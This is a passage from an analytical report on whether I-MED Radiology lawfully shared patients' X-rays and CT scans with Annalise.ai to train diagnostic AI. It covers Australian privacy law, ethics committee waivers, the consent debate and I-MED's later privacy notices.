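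For a patient with an ordinary chest X-ray, the OAIC's conclusion is reasonable, provided that nobody could reverse the hashes. It is less secure for people with rare conditions and for anyone whose head scan still showed a face. The published report does not contain enough evidence to settle those cases. Besides giving no sample size and mentioning no re-identification test, it does not say:

- whether the data included head scans and, if so, what I-MED did about faces;
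- whether the hashes used a secret key, and who held it;
- which details of age, sex and location remained;
- how I-MED found names in the free text of radiologists' reports;
- whether Annalise.ai ever had to delete the data.

I-MED sent about as many reports as studies, so the reports deserve more attention than they have had. A radiologist may mention a patient's name, relative or workplace mid-sentence, where software can miss it. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) describes language models finding personal details that both de-identification software and the reference answers used to grade it had missed. Deletion matters because matching tools keep improving, so a risk that was very low in 2022 may rise while someone still holds the files. The OAIC may be able to answer some of the open questions, since it spent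 more than six months questioning the companies.

### Is re-identification an offence?

Australian law added little to the contract's ban on re-identification. Re-identified data becomes personal information again, so an organisation covered by the Privacy Act must follow the APPs, as the OAIC noted in the Medicare case. That does not make re-identification itself a crime. In October 2016, after the Medicare release, the government introduced a bill to make re-identifying data published by federal agencies an offence. The bill lapsed in 2019, and it would not have covered data from a private company such as I-MED.

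The Attorney-General's Department revived the idea in its review of the Privacy Act, published in February 2023. It proposed consulting on a criminal offence for malicious re-identification, and separately banning organisations from re-identifying data they had obtained from someone other than the person concerned. The government accepted both proposals, at least in principle, that September. Parliament included neither in the privacy amendments it passed in late 2024, so re-identification was still not a general offence when the OAIC closed the I-MED case in July 2025.

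## Should patients have been asked, and are they asked now?

Because the OAIC decided that the scans were no longer personal information, it did not need to say whether I-MED could have shared them if they had been. That question still matters to patients whose scans may not have been adequately de-identified. It also applied to the few records that reached Annalise.ai with personal details in them, and the OAIC did not say what legal basis, if any, I-MED had for disclosing those.

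### Could I-MED have shared identifiable scans?

Under APP 6, I-MED would have needed either its patients' consent or an exception. The two plausible exceptions are for health research and for directly related purposes that patients would reasonably expect.

Consent is the easiest to rule out, because I-MED did not ask patients for it. Nor could I-MED have relied on their silence. The OAIC told developers in its October 2024 guidance on training AI models that they should generally not treat a failure to object as consent. A line in a privacy policy would also have been weak evidence of consent. Only 20 per cent of Australians read and understand privacy policies, according to *An imaging company gave its patients' X-rays and CT scans* (Carter and Prictor, 2024).

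To rely on the exception for related purposes, I-MED would first have had to show that sharing the scans was directly related to diagnosis, its reason for taking them. The National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), the government's medical research body, gives examples of directly related purposes in its *Guidelines approved under Section 95A of the Privacy Act 1988* (2024), including billing, reporting an adverse incident to an insurer, and clinical audits that aim to improve a particular treatment. I-MED gave the scans to a separate company, whose chest X-ray product has approval in more than 40 countries, as Crikey reported. That goes well beyond checking quality in I-MED's own clinics, though I-MED could have argued that software which helps its radiologists read X-rays resembles an audit.

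The exception also requires that patients would reasonably expect the new use, which the OAIC judges by what they expected when the organisation collected the information. The I-MED chest X-rays behind Annalise CXR dated from 2004 to 2019, and I-MED announced the venture only in December 2019, so very few of those patients could have expected it. The OAIC's spokesperson said in September 2024 that such an expectation "may" in many cases be difficult to establish for AI training, and the OAIC's October guidance changed "may" to "will". Carter and Prictor doubted that I-MED could rely on this exception.

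The OAIC wrote the guidance for generative AI, but noted that many of the same issues arise with narrow systems, such as one that only reads X-rays. The guidance appeared more than two years after I-MED's last transfer, so I-MED could not have followed it. The OAIC advises developers who cannot clearly meet both parts of the test to seek consent, offer an informed opt-out, or do both.

The OAIC's guidance also states that de-identifying personal information is itself a use for a secondary purpose, which is relevant to the defence I-MED actually used. In 2018 the OAIC had called de-identification a normal business practice. The two statements are compatible if patients would reasonably expect a clinic to de-identify their records, but that expectation is easier to accept when the aim is security than when it is to supply a commercial developer.

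The health research exception is more demanding. Section 16B(3) of the *Privacy Act 1988* (AustLII) sets four conditions for disclosing health information without consent.

| Condition | How I-MED's sharing compares |
|---|---|
| The disclosure is necessary for research or statistics relevant to public health or safety | Doubtful, because I-MED maintained that de-identified data was enough |
| It is impracticable to obtain consent | Arguable for old records, weaker for patients then attending its clinics |
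| The disclosure follows the NHMRC's guidelines, which require an ethics committee's approval | Unknown, because the reported approvals were for published studies |
| The organisation reasonably believes that the recipient will not disclose the information | Probably met, because the contract banned disclosure |

The requirement that a disclosure be "necessary" would have been the hardest for I-MED to meet. Under the OAIC's *Guide to Health Privacy* (2019), a disclosure is not necessary if de-identified information would achieve the same purpose. I-MED did not need the exception if its de-identification worked, and could not have used it if the process failed because of a fixable mistake, such as a weak hash, since better de-identified data would have served the same purpose. To rely on the exception, I-MED would have had to argue that nobody can de-identify scans properly and still train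 software on them, which would have contradicted the companies' public statements.

The OAIC says that extra cost or work does not by itself make it impracticable to ask patients, but missing contact details can, particularly in studies of old records. I-MED held names, addresses and phone numbers, though many of those from 2004 must have been out of date by 2020. It could have asked patients at the front desk when they came in for scans during the project.

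If the scans had been personal information, I-MED probably could not have shared them lawfully without asking patients, unless an ethics committee had approved the project and accepted that identifiable data was necessary.

### What an ethics committee can approve

Australia has hundreds of human research ethics committees, which review studies before they start. Under the NHMRC's guidelines, a committee may approve the use of health information without consent if the public interest in the research substantially outweighs the public interest in privacy. I-MED could have relied on written notice that a committee had approved Annalise.ai's collection of the data instead of applying for approval itself, but the approval had to be "for the particular purpose".

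Committees call this a *waiver of consent*. They apply the NHMRC's *National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research* (2025), which took effect in June 2026, according to the NHMRC. Carter and Prictor described much the same test under the previous edition. A committee must be satisfied, among other things, that:

- the research carries no more than low risk to participants;
- its benefits justify any risk of harm from not asking them;
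- asking is impracticable, for example because of the number or age of the records;
- there is no known or likely reason to think that participants would have refused;
- the researchers will protect participants' privacy and keep the data confidential;
- commercial use will not deprive participants of any financial benefit to which they are entitled.

A waiver excuses researchers from asking patients, but the institution must then publish a summary of the project.

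The condition about refusal is hard to judge because the survey Kind cited shows that most Australians want to be asked, but not how many would refuse.

Carter and Prictor pointed out that published research on Annalise.ai's products went through ethics committees, sometimes several, and that some of it had waivers. Crikey found that the University of Notre Dame Australia had approved the *Lancet Digital Health* study in 2020. That study tested how well radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the software. Approval for such a test does not by itself cover the transfer of up to 30 million imaging studies, including CT scans and ultrasounds, to build products for sale. The application may also have covered training the X-ray model, but the university did not publish it, which is normal, and its media team did not answer Crikey's request for a copy.

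The law requires committee review only for personal information, and the NHMRC's guidelines do not cover de-identified data. If I-MED's de-identification was good enough, neither the Privacy Act nor medical-device law required anyone outside the companies to review the project before it began. The TGA promised in its November 2024 briefing to clarify its guidance on privacy and on when it refers problems to the OAIC.

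### The argument over asking

Nicole Archer had a chest X-ray at I-MED in the mid-2010s and does not recall agreeing to let the company train AI on it. She told Crikey she would probably have agreed if asked, given the possible benefit and her family's experience of cancer. Finding out afterwards made her trust companies less, and she was reconsidering whether to use I-MED again. Carter and Prictor wrote in December 2024 that angry patients were reportedly avoiding the chain, but gave no numbers.

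Archer's complaint would apply even if nobody could identify her X-ray. Bruce Baer Arnold, a privacy expert, made a similar point, telling Crikey that specialists have traditionally regarded patients' data as their own property but should see themselves as its custodians. He called training AI on the data without patients' knowledge "ethically tacky", even if it had a sound legal basis. Arnold said he would gladly sign up for something that saved lives or cut costs, but he objected to a company choosing for him and then making a lot of money from it.

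Archer and several experts compared the case with that of Henrietta Lacks, an African-American woman. Researchers took her cells without her consent in 1951, and the cells later became the basis of much medical research and commerce. The comparison fits better on patients not being told and others profiting than on the loss of privacy, because scientists published the DNA sequence of Lacks's cells in 2013, whereas I-MED's contract banned publication of the scans.

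The consumer group CHOICE concluded from the OAIC's decision, in *AI is increasingly invading our medical privacy*, that clinics are free to use patients' data commercially without telling them. That overstates the decision, which depended on de-identification and on strict controls over the recipient. But an OAIC spokesperson told CHOICE that the APPs require consent "only in limited circumstances", and that training AI on personal information does not always require it.

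Enrico Coiera, who directs a health informatics centre at Macquarie University, told CHOICE that patients should be asked before anyone builds AI with their data, especially if the data might identify them. He said he would agree to the use of his own data if it was secure, de-identified and for non-commercial research. I-MED's project would not have met the last condition.

The best argument for not asking concerns the quality of the software. If researchers write to 200,000 people about their old records, Carter and Prictor explained, most will not reply, and the sample that remains will be small and biased. Suppose a condition appears on one scan in 4,000 and a tenth of the patients agree:

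- cases in the full set: 200,000 ÷ 4,000 = 50
- cases among those who agree: 50 × 0.1 = 5

Buchlak and colleagues needed at least 50 cases of a finding to include it in the brain CT model, so this condition would be excluded. Patients who agree may also differ from those who do not. For example, patients who have since died cannot reply, so the sample would lose many scans of fatal diseases. The software could then be worse at detecting those diseases.

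The clinical benefit also matters. In the *Lancet Digital Health* study, radiologists using Annalise CXR performed as well as or better than unassisted radiologists. I-MED said in its July 2025 statement that it had joined the project to improve patients' health and support accurate diagnosis. The risk of identification was probably low for most patients, and a consent form might have given them little control. CHOICE cited an estimate by Australia's consumer regulator that the average person would need 46 hours to read all the privacy policies they encounter in a month.

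These are good reasons not to require a signed form for every old scan, but much weaker reasons for telling patients nothing. The NHMRC's National Statement allows researchers to use an *opt-out*, which includes people unless they decline, when a project is too large for individual consent and needs nearly everyone to take part. Researchers must explain the project in plain language and give people a reasonable time to refuse before using their data.

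MedicineInsight, an Australian programme that collects general practice data, already works this way. Participating practices agree to display a poster and provide information sheets and opt-out forms, according to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Privacy security and governance*. I-MED could have done the same in its clinics from 2020. This approach would have missed former patients who never came back, but those who returned would have had a choice, and the data would probably have stayed nearly complete.

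Carter and Prictor also describe a newer model called *consent to governance*. Researchers and the community first agree on who will decide how the data is used and what rules they will follow. Each person then consents once to any future use approved under those rules. This would suit a company that keeps finding new uses for an archive, provided patients trusted the people making the decisions.

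### What I-MED tells patients now

By mid-2025, I-MED had begun asking for permission to use patients' scans to train AI. Crikey ran a story on the change on 30 June 2025, and a forum user shared its headline (Domino, in *I-MED now asking to use patients' scans to train AI*). A month later, InnovationAus reported that I-MED and a rival, PRP Diagnostic Imaging, were asking "providers" (probably meaning patients) for permission to use their scans.

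I-MED's public notices do not describe such a choice. In its privacy policy, *Your privacy*, which took effect on 1 December 2025, the company states that it may de-identify patients' information for projects listed on its website, but it mentions no way to opt in or out. Patients can ask I-MED to anonymise their records after a scan, but their images would then no longer be linked to their medical record, which could make later scans harder to interpret. The company may offer a choice on its clinic forms or in its separate collection statement.

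The policy also covers information that I-MED has not de-identified. The company lists "system training and technical enhancements (including AI)" among the ways it may use personal and sensitive information to improve its services. The policy also allows I-MED to send such information to "authorised technology partners" for them to de-identify, so patients' identifying details can leave the company before anyone has removed them.

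The previous policy, dated September 2023 and still on I-MED's website in October 2025, already mentioned de-identified data projects. But Wilson had found nothing about training AI in the company's privacy statement in September 2024. Either the wording about data projects was too vague to count as a mention of AI training, or I-MED added it later without changing the date. I-MED also said in the old policy that it would treat patients' continued use of its services as consent to any changes, but it dropped that sentence from the new policy.

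The list of projects is more informative. In 2025, I-MED listed only its work with Annalise.ai. By late November 2026, I-MED's *How We Use Technology to Improve Patient Care* listed six projects. In one, I-MED sends de-identified data to the company Solventum to improve a speech recognition tool that I-MED's radiologists use to prepare reports. In another, AI Typist, I-MED trains its own speech recognition model on de-identified recordings of radiologists' dictation. The page gives each project's purpose and the kind of data involved, far more than patients could learn in 2020, but it does not mention consent or an opt-out.

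The entry for Annalise.ai says that de-identified data "is securely shared with Annalise.ai", but gives no dates or volumes. The OAIC recorded no transfers after January 2022, so the present tense may mean that I-MED has started sharing scans again, perhaps from patients who gave permission. Or the entry may be out of date, because its wording has not changed since 2025 and Harrison.ai has absorbed Annalise.ai.

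Asking new patients does not help those whose scans I-MED had already shared by January 2022. I-MED's notices offer these earlier patients no way to withdraw, and withdrawal might be difficult. To find one person's scans in the copy that Annalise.ai received, I-MED would have to recreate or look up the codes that replaced the patient's name and ID number.
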